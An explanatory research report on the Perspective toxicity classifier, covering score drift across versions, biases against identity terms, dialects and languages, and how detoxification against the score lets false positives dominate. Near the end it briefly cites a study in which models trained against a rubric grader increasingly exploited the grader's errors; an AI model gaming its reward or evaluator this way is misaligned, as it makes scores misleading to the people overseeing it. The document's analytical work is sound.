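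On those ordinary tasks, average toxicity was low and similar for every model. That is reassuring, but it makes the metric less useful for comparing models. When very little text is toxic, false positives make up a larger share of what the classifier flags, and the remaining differences between models may reflect their topics or style more than toxicity.

HELM also included RealToxicityPrompts as a separate test but scored it differently, as Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) describe in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. HELM generated five continuations per prompt instead of 25, which alone lowers Toxicity Probability from 0.22 to 0.05 for the harmless model with the 1% false-flag rate.

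HELM also counted identical continuations once but still divided by five. A model that wrote the same toxic sentence five times would get a Toxic Fraction of 0.2 for that prompt, while a model that wrote five different toxic sentences would get 1.0. HELM also used Perspective's score for the first section of a text, while the original test used the score for the whole text. Two papers could therefore report quite different quantities as "toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts".

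### Scoring the same text again

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective. To see how this had affected published results, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023. The text had not changed since 2020, but the number of prompts counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in the published dataset to 11,676. These counts give a 46% drop, although the paper reports 49%. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had scored in the top quarter of the toxicity scale, about 5,000 still did.

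Many of the largest changes look like corrections. "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" scored 0.84 in 2020 and 0.11 in 2023. The score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Most of the largest increases were for compound or misspelt swear words that the old version had missed. These extreme cases suggest that the classifier had improved, but they can't establish that Jigsaw was right about the other ten thousand prompts.

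A newspaper that uses Perspective to moderate comments wants the latest version, and it doesn't matter if last year's scores were higher. But a researcher comparing this year's language model with last year's needs to score both with the same version, even if that version wrongly rates mentions of arthropods as toxic. Jigsaw did not let users call older versions and said it could not announce every update.

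HELM was exposed to this problem because its maintainers added models over time and left the old scores in place. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of the 37 models then on the list. The Toxic Fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd (first being the least toxic) when its Toxic Fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Recently added models kept their scores. Those from Cohere, the company where Pozzobon and colleagues worked, stayed among the least toxic.

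The retraining only partly explains these moves. A Microsoft model dropped two places although its score did not change, and an Anthropic model dropped five places when its score changed by 0.002. After the rescoring, the models ranked 23rd to 34th were all within 0.011 of one another. With five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, and about a tenth of them toxic, the standard error of each score is around 0.004 at best. Many of the differences between neighbouring ranks were probably never meaningful, and freezing the classifier would not have changed that.

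Researchers can also mix Perspective versions within a single result. RealToxicityPrompts reports results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many researchers kept the 2020 prompt labels but scored new continuations with the current version. The "toxic" group then still includes the prompts about arthropods and the football club, which rarely lead to toxic continuations, so the model appears less toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues relabelled the prompts with the 2023 version, only the more toxic prompts remained in the group, and the models' toxicity scores rose.

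Papers on reducing toxicity had the same problem, because they often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers. UDDIA, a newer method, had a published Expected Maximum Toxicity of 33.2%, but the same outputs scored 23.6% a few months later. Scores were generally falling as Jigsaw retrained the API, so a new method could look better than older ones just because it was scored later. UDDIA compared less favorably with the older methods after Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them all.

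Their remedy for benchmarks like HELM takes little work. The maintainers would keep a fixed set of control texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, they would rescore every model or mark the old results as out of date.

### Who used it, and for what

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases for research that used or studied Perspective and found 241 papers.

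| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a baseline, usually for research on detecting toxicity or hate speech | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure online discourse in social science | 50 |
| To filter training data for language models | 29 |
| As the object of criticism | 18 |

The true number is probably higher, because the full text of 57 candidates could not be obtained and 12 of the 241 papers were found only by tracing the sources of datasets. The split between categories is approximate, because one person assigned them and a language model that labelled the same papers as a check agreed on the type of use 80% of the time.

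Even the largest group contains little evidence that Perspective measures toxicity. Comparing Perspective with a hate-speech benchmark tests how well a toxicity score predicts hate speech. Labels in toxicity benchmarks usually come from Jigsaw's own annotation scheme or a descendant of it. Good agreement then means that the classifier has learned the scheme, which Campbell and Fiske would have called reliability rather than validity.

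### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Hartmann and colleagues' most serious criticism is that Perspective was used both to filter training data (29 papers) and to evaluate models (61 papers). Some developers, including Google and DeepMind, removed text that Perspective flagged before training a language model. Researchers then used Perspective to measure how toxic the resulting models were.

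Suppose the same classifier is used to filter a model's training data and to test its output, and it wrongly flags friendly banter that contains swearing. The filter removes most of the banter, so the model seldom writes any and gets a good score. The model may now be worse at understanding people who talk like that, but the toxicity test can't detect the loss because it penalises the same banter. Suppose the classifier also misses contempt expressed in polite language. The contempt passes the filter, and the test misses it again when the model reproduces it. In both cases the model gets a better score than it deserves. A separate classifier with different faults, or a panel of human readers, would have some chance of detecting these errors.

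The harm falls unevenly because Perspective rates some dialects and some mentions of minority groups as more toxic than they are. Gehman and colleagues warned in 2020 that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors.

Some researchers used Perspective for both training and evaluation. They trained a system on text that Perspective had labeled toxic or non-toxic, used that system to try to make a language model less toxic, and then used Perspective to measure whether it had worked. A good result is evidence that the method lowers Perspective scores, but not necessarily that it lowers toxicity.

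It is hard to say how much damage this did. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests on a survey of papers and on qualitative evidence. They did not measure the effect on any particular model, and their counts don't show how many models went through both the filter and the test.

### Results outside the original purpose

Some of the 241 papers used the toxicity score to measure toxicity, while others used it to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models. Hartmann and colleagues considered the worst of this second group to be the papers that never mentioned the change of concept.

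One example they give is *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022), which scored all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009 and found a 23% rise in incivility over a decade. In 2025, Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin compared Perspective scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of political incivility. Their best F1 at any threshold was 0.33, according to Hartmann and colleagues. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags. If both shares were one in three, F1 would be 0.33, and two out of every three flagged tweets would be civil.

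The trend could be real despite the low F1. A high F1 is harder to get when few tweets are uncivil, and a classifier that makes the same mistakes every year can still detect a real change. But the change might be in something other than incivility. Members of Congress may have started to swear more, or to write more about subjects that attract high scores. A claim about incivility over time therefore needs human labels from early and late in the period, even if the overall correlation is good.

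Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Anna Talas and Alice Hutchings that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. The 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts fit within that limit, but many chatbot answers are longer, and anything after about the first 80 words would not affect the score.

A general toxicity score can miss a specific harm such as misogyny. *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023) trained one copy of a language model on posts from each of two Reddit forums for lonely men, r/Incels and r/ForeverAlone, and gave both copies the RealToxicityPrompts prompts. The forums covered similar topics, but earlier research had found that r/Incels, which Reddit banned in 2017, was much more misogynistic, so a measure of misogyny ought to rate the r/Incels model as worse.

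They had planned to use Perspective, but Jigsaw would not raise their limit of one request per second. At that rate, scoring 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts would take about 29 days per model. They instead used Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw had released for public competitions.

Detoxify gave mixed results. The r/Incels model had a lower average worst-case toxicity score than the original model. But both trained models had a larger share of continuations above the threshold than the original did, and the r/Incels model had the largest. A word list that specialists had compiled to study misogyny gave the expected order, with the r/Incels model worst and the r/ForeverAlone model slightly better than the original.

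The study is preliminary, and it is evidence about Perspective only to the extent that Detoxify behaves like Perspective. One of Detoxify's two summaries ranked the forums correctly, so it detected some of the difference between them. The word list may also have had an advantage, because its compilers designed it for communities like these, and it may partly have been detecting the forums' vocabulary. The researchers could check this by reading the outputs, which they had not yet done.

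### A well-documented failure

Perspective's faults are easy to list partly because Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, released training comments and reported early on that the classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Hartmann and colleagues concede that their paper concentrates on known problems and may not give enough weight to situations where the service worked well. They write that the amount of criticism "should not be read as evidence" that Perspective was worse than closed tools that nobody can inspect. They also report that Perspective did better than academic hate-speech models in realistic tests, though all of them, including Perspective, did badly.

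Critics object that Perspective documents nothing about who its annotators were, so nobody can trace a bias back to the people who produced it. That seems to be true of the proprietary data, but the objection may be slightly too harsh. *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a public set of more than 100,000 comments with toxicity labels, includes each worker's judgements and some demographic information, so researchers can at least study how those labels vary with the rater.

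### The closure and the archive

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the company is closing Perspective API because advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind and because it wants to work on other problems. Jigsaw is not offering to help users move to a replacement. Researchers were still publishing results from Perspective after the announcement. In a May 2026 paper, for example, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used it to study hostility between partisans on X during the 2024 US presidential election.

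After 31 December, nobody will be able to check a Perspective score by running the text again. Hartmann and colleagues therefore ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 and released the results. The archive has scores for 5.9 million texts, about 96% of those they submitted. Most of the texts that failed were in languages Perspective did not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each record contains the toxicity score, the five narrower scores and the time of the request, but not the text. Users have to get the text from the original dataset, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

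The archive will be useful for studying Perspective and for testing its successors. Developers of a new classifier can run it on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. RealToxicityPrompts is included, so researchers can compare its 2020 scores with those from 2026. They can also keep looking for biases in the scores after the service has shut down.

The archive can't be used to score new models. RealToxicityPrompts requires each model to write new continuations, and the archive has no scores for text that did not exist in the summer of 2026. A model released in 2027 therefore can't have a Perspective score that is comparable with GPT-3's. The archive also can't reproduce the versions of Perspective that researchers used in 2019 or 2021, so scores from those versions are available only if the researchers saved them. The service showed no version number when Hartmann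 and colleagues collected their scores, so the time of each request is the archive's only evidence of which version produced each score.

Researchers could train a new classifier to imitate the archived scores, but it would copy Perspective's mistakes too. About a third of the archive comes from a single collection of online comments, so the imitation might be least reliable on the kind of text that language models write. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the Perspective models and the annotation guidelines. If Jigsaw does, researchers will be able to run one fixed version on any text.

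## Unequal toxicity scores across identity terms, dialects and languages

After Jigsaw reported that its classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man", researchers found similar errors with African American English, German, and English that contained Hindi words. Unequal scores violate measurement invariance only if the texts being compared are equally toxic. Researchers therefore try to compare texts that differ only in identity term, dialect or language, but such texts are difficult to produce.

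### Keeping the content the same

Swapping one identity term for another in the same sentence is the most tightly controlled test for unequal scores. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) reported in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic, although neither sentence is rude.

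Insults are harder to match across groups than neutral sentences, because an insult aimed at a persecuted minority may do more harm than the same words aimed at a majority. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) used 34 neutral sentence pairs in its swapping test and left out toxic pairs because they were too difficult to construct. Neutral pairs can show that a classifier wrongly flags one group's name, but not that it misses abuse of that group.

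With dialects and languages, most of the words change.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Identity term in a template sentence | Every other word | The term's connotations |
| Dialect of a short phrase | The literal message | The tone, for readers who don't speak the dialect |
| Dialect, across large samples of tweets | The platform and the classifier | Topic, audience and actual rudeness |
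| Language, by translation | The topic and most of the message | The strength of swear words and idioms |

Some expressions cannot be compared across languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a test of hate-speech classifiers in ten languages, leaves out slurs that a community has reclaimed for its own use, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

### Harmless sentences that name a group

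In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw traced the "gay man" error to the training data. Their classifier had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in their test set, more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier could therefore do well on the training data by treating the word as evidence of toxicity.

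To measure the error, they put 51 identity terms into template sentences such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then calculated the false-positive rate for each term, FPR_t, and added up its distance from the overall rate:

Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

The sum is zero if the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences equally often whatever the term.

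They also showed that a standard accuracy measure, the area under the curve (AUC), can miss the problem. AUC is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. In an invented example, a classifier has an AUC of 0.93 on comments containing "tall", on those containing "average" and on those containing "short", but only 0.79 on all the comments together. It raises the scores of comments containing "short" so much that many harmless comments about short people outscore toxic comments about others. Good accuracy within each group is therefore not evidence of invariance between groups.

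### African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) begins with pairs of phrases that speakers of African American English consider equally harmless. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

They then trained their own classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The first classifier misclassified 46.3% of tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of tweets in what they called White-aligned English. The second classifier's false-positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

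The first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%). Annotators had presumably labelled most of the African American English tweets in that collection offensive, so a classifier that labelled nearly all of them offensive usually matched their labels but tended to misclassify the few harmless tweets.

The first collection came from searches for words in a hate-speech database, so its tweets were not typical. Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on much larger samples of ordinary tweets. The average probability that each classifier gave its "offensive" or "abusive" label was about twice as high for African American English. Among users who had reported their race, the first classifier's average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white users. These comparisons use different tweets for each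 group and assume, as Sap and colleagues state, that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

Perspective's scores, collected in December 2018, also rose with markers of the dialect. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections but only about 0.05 in the ordinary tweets. A correlation shrinks when one group is a small part of the sample, so the effect on each tweet may not have been negligible, but 0.05 is much weaker evidence than the pair of phrases suggests. But Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five datasets and found the same kind of bias in every one.

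### Reclaimed slurs and counterspeech

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) reversed the design by keeping an offensive word and changing how the sentence used it. One hateful test sentence is "That's only natural for a queer like you", and a harmless one is "We fought hard for queer rights." The suite has 29 tests, including some for counterspeech, which quotes or mentions hate to oppose it.

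*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises the results of testing four classifiers, two of them commercial, on reclaimed slurs. They correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless uses. They made almost no mistakes on harmless swearing such as "That's a great fucking idea", so coarse language alone can't explain the failures. The training data probably contained plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

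Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues report that Perspective did better overall than the academic classifiers and showed no systematic bias against any target group, but had trouble with reclaimed slurs, counterspeech and negated hate. HateCheck tests for hate speech, which is a narrower concept than toxicity. A comment that quotes a slur to condemn it isn't hateful, but it might still make some readers leave a discussion.

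### What later audits found

These results are for classifiers from 2017 to 2020, and Jigsaw retrained Perspective many times afterwards. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial services, including Perspective, using datasets in which half the texts were hateful. The services still over-flagged counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people.

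Perspective's errors depended heavily on the kind of text. It wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, a set of short and often explicit posts. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set in which the hate is mostly implicit, it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Its AUC on ToxiGen was fairly high, at 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful statements.

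For individual groups they used pinned AUC, which Dixon and colleagues devised to catch the problem in the "short" example. It is calculated on a set of texts, half about the group and half drawn from the whole dataset. On one collection of news comments, Perspective scored 86% for texts about LGBTQIA+ people, 87% for texts about Black people and 98% for texts about Latinx people. It was still one of the two most balanced services in the audit. Jigsaw's researchers have since published a paper on the measure's limitations, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

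Newer classifiers also have unequal error rates across languages. In 2026, Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems on implicit hate and on harmless texts that resemble hate, using HateCheck and its multilingual version. Qwen3Guard-8B, a language model trained to screen chatbot requests, wrongly flagged 26.2% of the harmless English texts and missed 8.6% of the implicit hate. In Arabic it wrongly flagged 28.7% and missed 63.4%. In Hindi written in the Latin alphabet it wrongly flagged 19.9%, its lowest rate in any of the eleven languages, but missed 77.1%. Measuring only false positives would therefore make the model appear to treat Hindi speakers best.

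Sabadin and colleagues work partly for a company that builds moderation tools, and they tested the screening models on a task the models weren't intended for. Still, in both languages, native speakers separated the same texts far better than the models did.

Chance alone can be expected to produce a gap between the best- and worst-served languages. If ten languages have the same true error rate of 10% and researchers test 100 texts in each, the highest and lowest observed rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average.

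### German tweets and a Hindi insult

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective gave German text unusually high scores. In a sample of 2.7 million tweets from eleven European countries, the median score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 elsewhere. Among tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the median was 0.132 for 1.2 million German tweets and 0.026 for 1.5 million Italian ones.

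The German tweets about vaccines might have been ruder than those in other languages, so Nogara and colleagues machine-translated the tweets into English and scored them again. The German tweets' median score fell to 0.012. In a random sample of 10,000, the median difference in score between a German tweet and its translation was 0.085, whereas the Italian tweets' scores hardly changed.

Italian tweets scored higher when translated into German than into English. This is evidence against the explanation that translation software lowered the English scores by softening German swear words, because software is unlikely to add insults that the Italian didn't contain. Summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are seldom abusive in any language, also scored higher in German than in English.

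A difference of 0.085 would not push a typical tweet over a threshold, but the difference was much larger for some tweets. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator relying on Perspective would have removed about ten times more tweets in the original German than in translation. Nogara and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.9 between a tweet's German score and the drop after translation. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because most translated tweets scored close to zero, so the drop nearly equaled the German score.

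Perspective could also miss an obvious insult. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perspective gave an otherwise English sentence containing a strong Hindi swear word a score of 0.10, compared with 0.97 when the word was replaced by its English equivalent. The example tests a borrowed word common in Indian posts written in English, so it is weak evidence about text written entirely in Hindi.

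In the same paper, "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17 (Tamilians are people from Tamil Nadu, in southern India). So the classifier could score Indian users' language too high as well as too low. These are single sentences chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often either error happened.

### Possible causes

Skewed training data is the best-supported cause of the gaps between identity terms, because the gaps shrank when Dixon and colleagues changed the data. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that comments with each over-represented term would be toxic about as often as other comments of the same length. They then measured how far each term's false-positive rate was from the overall rate and added up the differences. The sum fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, while adding 4,620 random passages did not reduce it.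 A sum over 51 terms can't exceed 51, so these figures probably pool the ten copies they trained of each classifier. If so, a term's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average before the change and 10 points after.

Annotators' beliefs may also contribute to the unequal scores. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their own attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of –0.51). They were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist, though this correlation was weak (0.09). Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect. A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, gave broadly similar results.

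Raters' beliefs may better explain why classifiers miss racism than why they over-flag a dialect. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts agreed somewhat more with the racism ratings of people with high levels of racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people with low levels (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues called this part of their work a pilot.

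Annotators may also lack context. In the 2019 study, workers rated 1,351 tweets, and some workers first learned each tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. Answers counted as 0 for "no", 0.5 for "maybe" and 1 for "yes". For tweets in African American English, the average answer to whether the tweet could offend anyone was 0.55 without this information and 0.44 when workers knew either the likely dialect or the likely race.

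The experiment shows that labels depend on instructions, but it doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of context. Workers also read in the extra instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, which nearly gave them the answer. Some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Finally, people may understand a text and still disagree about how offensive it is. In the 2021 study, people with more traditional values found ordinary swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), and neither side was clearly mistaken. Ghosh and colleagues asked people in seven countries to rate words that Perspective associated with toxicity. Indian raters found one group of words, including "muslim" and "hindu", no more offensive than words that barely affected the score, which suggests a fault in the classifier. Nigerian raters found the corresponding group,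 which included "feminist" and "africans" but also "maggot", more offensive than the researchers had expected.

Such disagreement complicates the test of invariance, because one group of readers can find two texts equally toxic when another group does not. A researcher therefore has to specify whose judgement determines whether the texts are equally toxic.

### Measuring a gap without being able to explain it

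Outsiders could measure a gap by sending Perspective two matched sentences and comparing the scores, but any of the causes above could have produced it. To tell the causes apart, researchers would have needed the training texts, each annotator's labels and instructions, and the ability to retrain the classifier with one thing changed. Dixon and colleagues had all of this for their Wikipedia classifier. Hartmann and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on Perspective's closure that nobody outside Jigsaw could determine whether the service over-flagged a dialect because of who the annotators were, what Jigsaw told them, or which texts they read.

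A few values, each repeated exactly to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. Human disagreement was unlikely to produce this pattern, so Nogara and colleagues suspected an error inside the model. They found that neither umlauts nor individual words explained it, and as outsiders they couldn't investigate further.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used a statistical method that estimates how much each word adds to a score to show that the services relied on identity terms. But knowing that "black" raised a score doesn't explain whether the effect came from the training comments, the annotators or something else.

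### The developers' replies and attempts at debiasing

Jigsaw responded mostly by publishing data and research. Its *Research* page lists about two million comments, labeled for toxicity and for the identities they mention, that Jigsaw released through a public competition on unintended bias. Borkan and colleagues used such labels to test for bias on real comments instead of sentences built from templates, with measures that don't depend on a classification threshold.

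Jigsaw's researchers also studied the other suspected causes and found that raters' identities affected how they labelled comments about identity. In another study, showing annotators the preceding comment changed a significant subset of the labels, but giving classifiers the same context did not seem to improve their performance.

Correcting the training data in Dixon and colleagues' experiment barely reduced the AUC on ordinary comments, from 0.960 to 0.959. False-negative rates also became more equal across identity terms, which answers the concern that the classifier would start to miss abuse of the groups those terms name. However, the correction left about 70% of the original false-positive gap, and it requires someone to list the identity terms in advance.

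Dialect bias is harder to fix this way because no short list of words defines a dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training instead. A second model learns to predict a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation, while the classifier learns to detect toxicity and make the dialect hard to predict. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English with little effect on overall performance.

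### How the bias alters a comparison of two models

Suppose two language models each write 10,000 passages, of which 1% are toxic. The only difference is that model A mentions gay people in 2% of its passages and model B in 20%. For both models, passages that mention gay people are toxic at the same 1% rate as passages that don't.

A classifier catches 80% of toxic passages. It wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages that don't mention gay people and 10% of those that do.

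| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic passages flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless passages flagged, no mention | 97 | 79 |
| Harmless passages flagged, with mention | 20 | 198 |
| Total flagged | 197 (2.0%) | 357 (3.6%) |

Model B appears 1.8 times as toxic as model A, although they are equally toxic. If debiasing narrowed the 9-point gap in false-positive rates by 29%, as in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, model B would still appear worse, by 1.1 percentage points instead of 1.6. A developer could get the better score by training a model to avoid the subject.

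Reporting the two kinds of passage separately solves the problem in this example, because for both models the classifier flags 10.7% of the passages that mention gay people and 1.8% of the others. With real models, an evaluator would have to know which words or dialects affect the classifier, and would need human labels to tell whether any remaining difference between the models within a category was real.

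## What happens when a model is trained to lower its toxicity score

Developers use toxicity scores to change models as well as to compare them. In a process called detoxification, they remove high-scoring documents from the training data, discard high-scoring outputs, or steer the model towards low scores as it generates text. They then report how far the score has fallen. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested whether human readers also found the resulting text less toxic.

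### Three ways to lower the score

Their model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a large collection of web text that had already been filtered using a list of swear words and slurs. They tried three interventions on it, alone and in combination.

They filtered the training data by scoring the documents in C4 with Perspective and removing those above a threshold, then trained a new copy of the model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. For moderating comments they would advise a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, so even their mildest threshold, 0.2, removed documents whose scores didn't clearly indicate toxicity.

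To filter the outputs, the researchers had the model write up to four continuations of each prompt. They kept the first one that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed. They trained a separate classifier for filtering so that Perspective would not be used both to select the outputs and to score them. But its training comments came from a dataset released by Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective, so the two classifiers may have shared some errors.

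Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) steers a model's output using a small classifier that predicts toxicity from the model's internal state. PPLM adjusts that state to lower the predicted toxicity while keeping the model's word choices close to the original ones.

The table gives Toxicity Probability, the share of prompts for which Perspective flags at least one of 25 continuations.

| Intervention | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
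|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Steering | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

If the continuations were independent, a Toxicity Probability of 0.01 would mean that Perspective flagged about one continuation in 2,500. Because the classifier was often wrong, Welbl and colleagues doubted that further improvements at this level meant much, so they used human raters.

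### What the human raters found

The researchers prepared 300 texts for each setting, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text. The raters saw the prompt and the continuation, and judged whether the continuation added to the toxicity, using Jigsaw's labels. Because high scores had become rare, the researchers included more high-scoring texts than a random sample would contain, then weighted the ratings to compensate. Agreement between raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the original model and 0.48 across all models.

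With few exceptions, settings with a lower average Perspective score also had a lower average human toxicity rating. *DExperts* (2021), which introduced another detoxification method, also supports this. Its raters compared text from the new model with text from the original GPT-2 and three other detoxified models, and chose the new model's text as less toxic more often in all four comparisons. So if one model has a Toxicity Probability of 0.87 and another has 0.08, the second very probably writes less toxic text.

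Welbl and colleagues looked at continuations that Perspective had scored above 0.75. As detoxification got stronger, human raters considered fewer of these toxic, and after the strongest interventions most were false positives. Examples include a description of a Belgian-style ale, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons, which scored 0.95.

With all three interventions combined, only three of the sampled texts were in the highest score band, so the evidence there is thin. The correlations between human ratings and Perspective scores are also less consistent than the headline finding suggests, because they did not fall with every added intervention. The correlation was 0.49 for the original model, 0.30 after the strictest training filter and 0.17 after the output filter as well, but it rose back to 0.49 when the researchers added steering. With steering alone it was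 0.59. Correlations from a few hundred texts are noisy, and the researchers had removed repetitive outputs from the steered models before the rating, which may have raised the correlations for those models.

### How the classifier's errors come to dominate

A classifier can become misleading in this way without becoming less accurate. Suppose a model writes 100,000 passages, and a classifier catches 80% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A developer then makes the model less toxic in two steps.

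| Toxic passages written | Toxic passages flagged | Harmless passages flagged | Harmless share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 950 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 55% |
| 100 | 80 | 999 | 93% |

The error rates are the same in every row, but the share of flagged passages that are toxic falls from four in five at the start to fewer than one in ten at the end. The number of flagged passages falls by 78%, while the number of toxic passages falls by 98%, so up to this point the score understates the improvement.

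Of the 1,079 flagged passages, only 80 are toxic and the other 999 are harmless, so removing every toxic passage would lower the total by just 7%. To lower the score further, the developer has to stop the model from writing harmless text that the classifier mistakes for toxic text, such as descriptions of beer or mentions of gay people.

Real detoxification is more complicated than the table shows, because filters remove some false positives along with the toxic text. In the strongest settings, Perspective flagged so little text that its false-positive rate must have been far below 1%. False positives will still make up a growing share of the flagged text if the toxic text disappears faster than they do.

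This also affects what a high score means. Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's score as a calibrated probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the scores do not correspond to any real-world quantity, because Jigsaw normalised them to a distribution unlike that of any real collection of texts. Even if the scores were well calibrated on ordinary comments, the same score would imply a much lower chance of toxicity in a collection where toxic text is very rare.

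Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too sweeping for toxicity scores. The average score remained a fair guide to whether detoxification had worked at all, but small remaining differences and individual high scores were not reliable evidence of toxicity.

Training against a scorer can also make its errors more common, by rewarding text that the scorer wrongly rates as good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained on medical and scientific questions made real progress while increasingly exploiting the grader's errors, so a rising score could reflect both.

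### Text by and about minorities

In the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% in the original model. If the number of flagged outputs with that word had stayed the same, the total number flagged would have had to fall by 86% to produce this change. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

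An output that mentions gay people can be toxic, so these percentages are not false-positive rates. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text. Researchers measure this by *loss*, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next. After the strictest filter, the model's loss on web text was about the same as that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, with 417 million parameters. Human raters noticed almost no difference in grammar or comprehensibility, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the decline in prediction.

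Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but after filtering, the loss rose more for actresses. Among sentences about the four ethnic groups, the original model predicted those about Hispanic Americans best, and filtering worsened these predictions the most. The original model already predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering widened that gap. The first two results are more informative because filtering created disparities that the original model did not have.

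Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) reported the same pattern in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. All four methods were based on comments that people had labelled for toxicity. With one of them, PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities.

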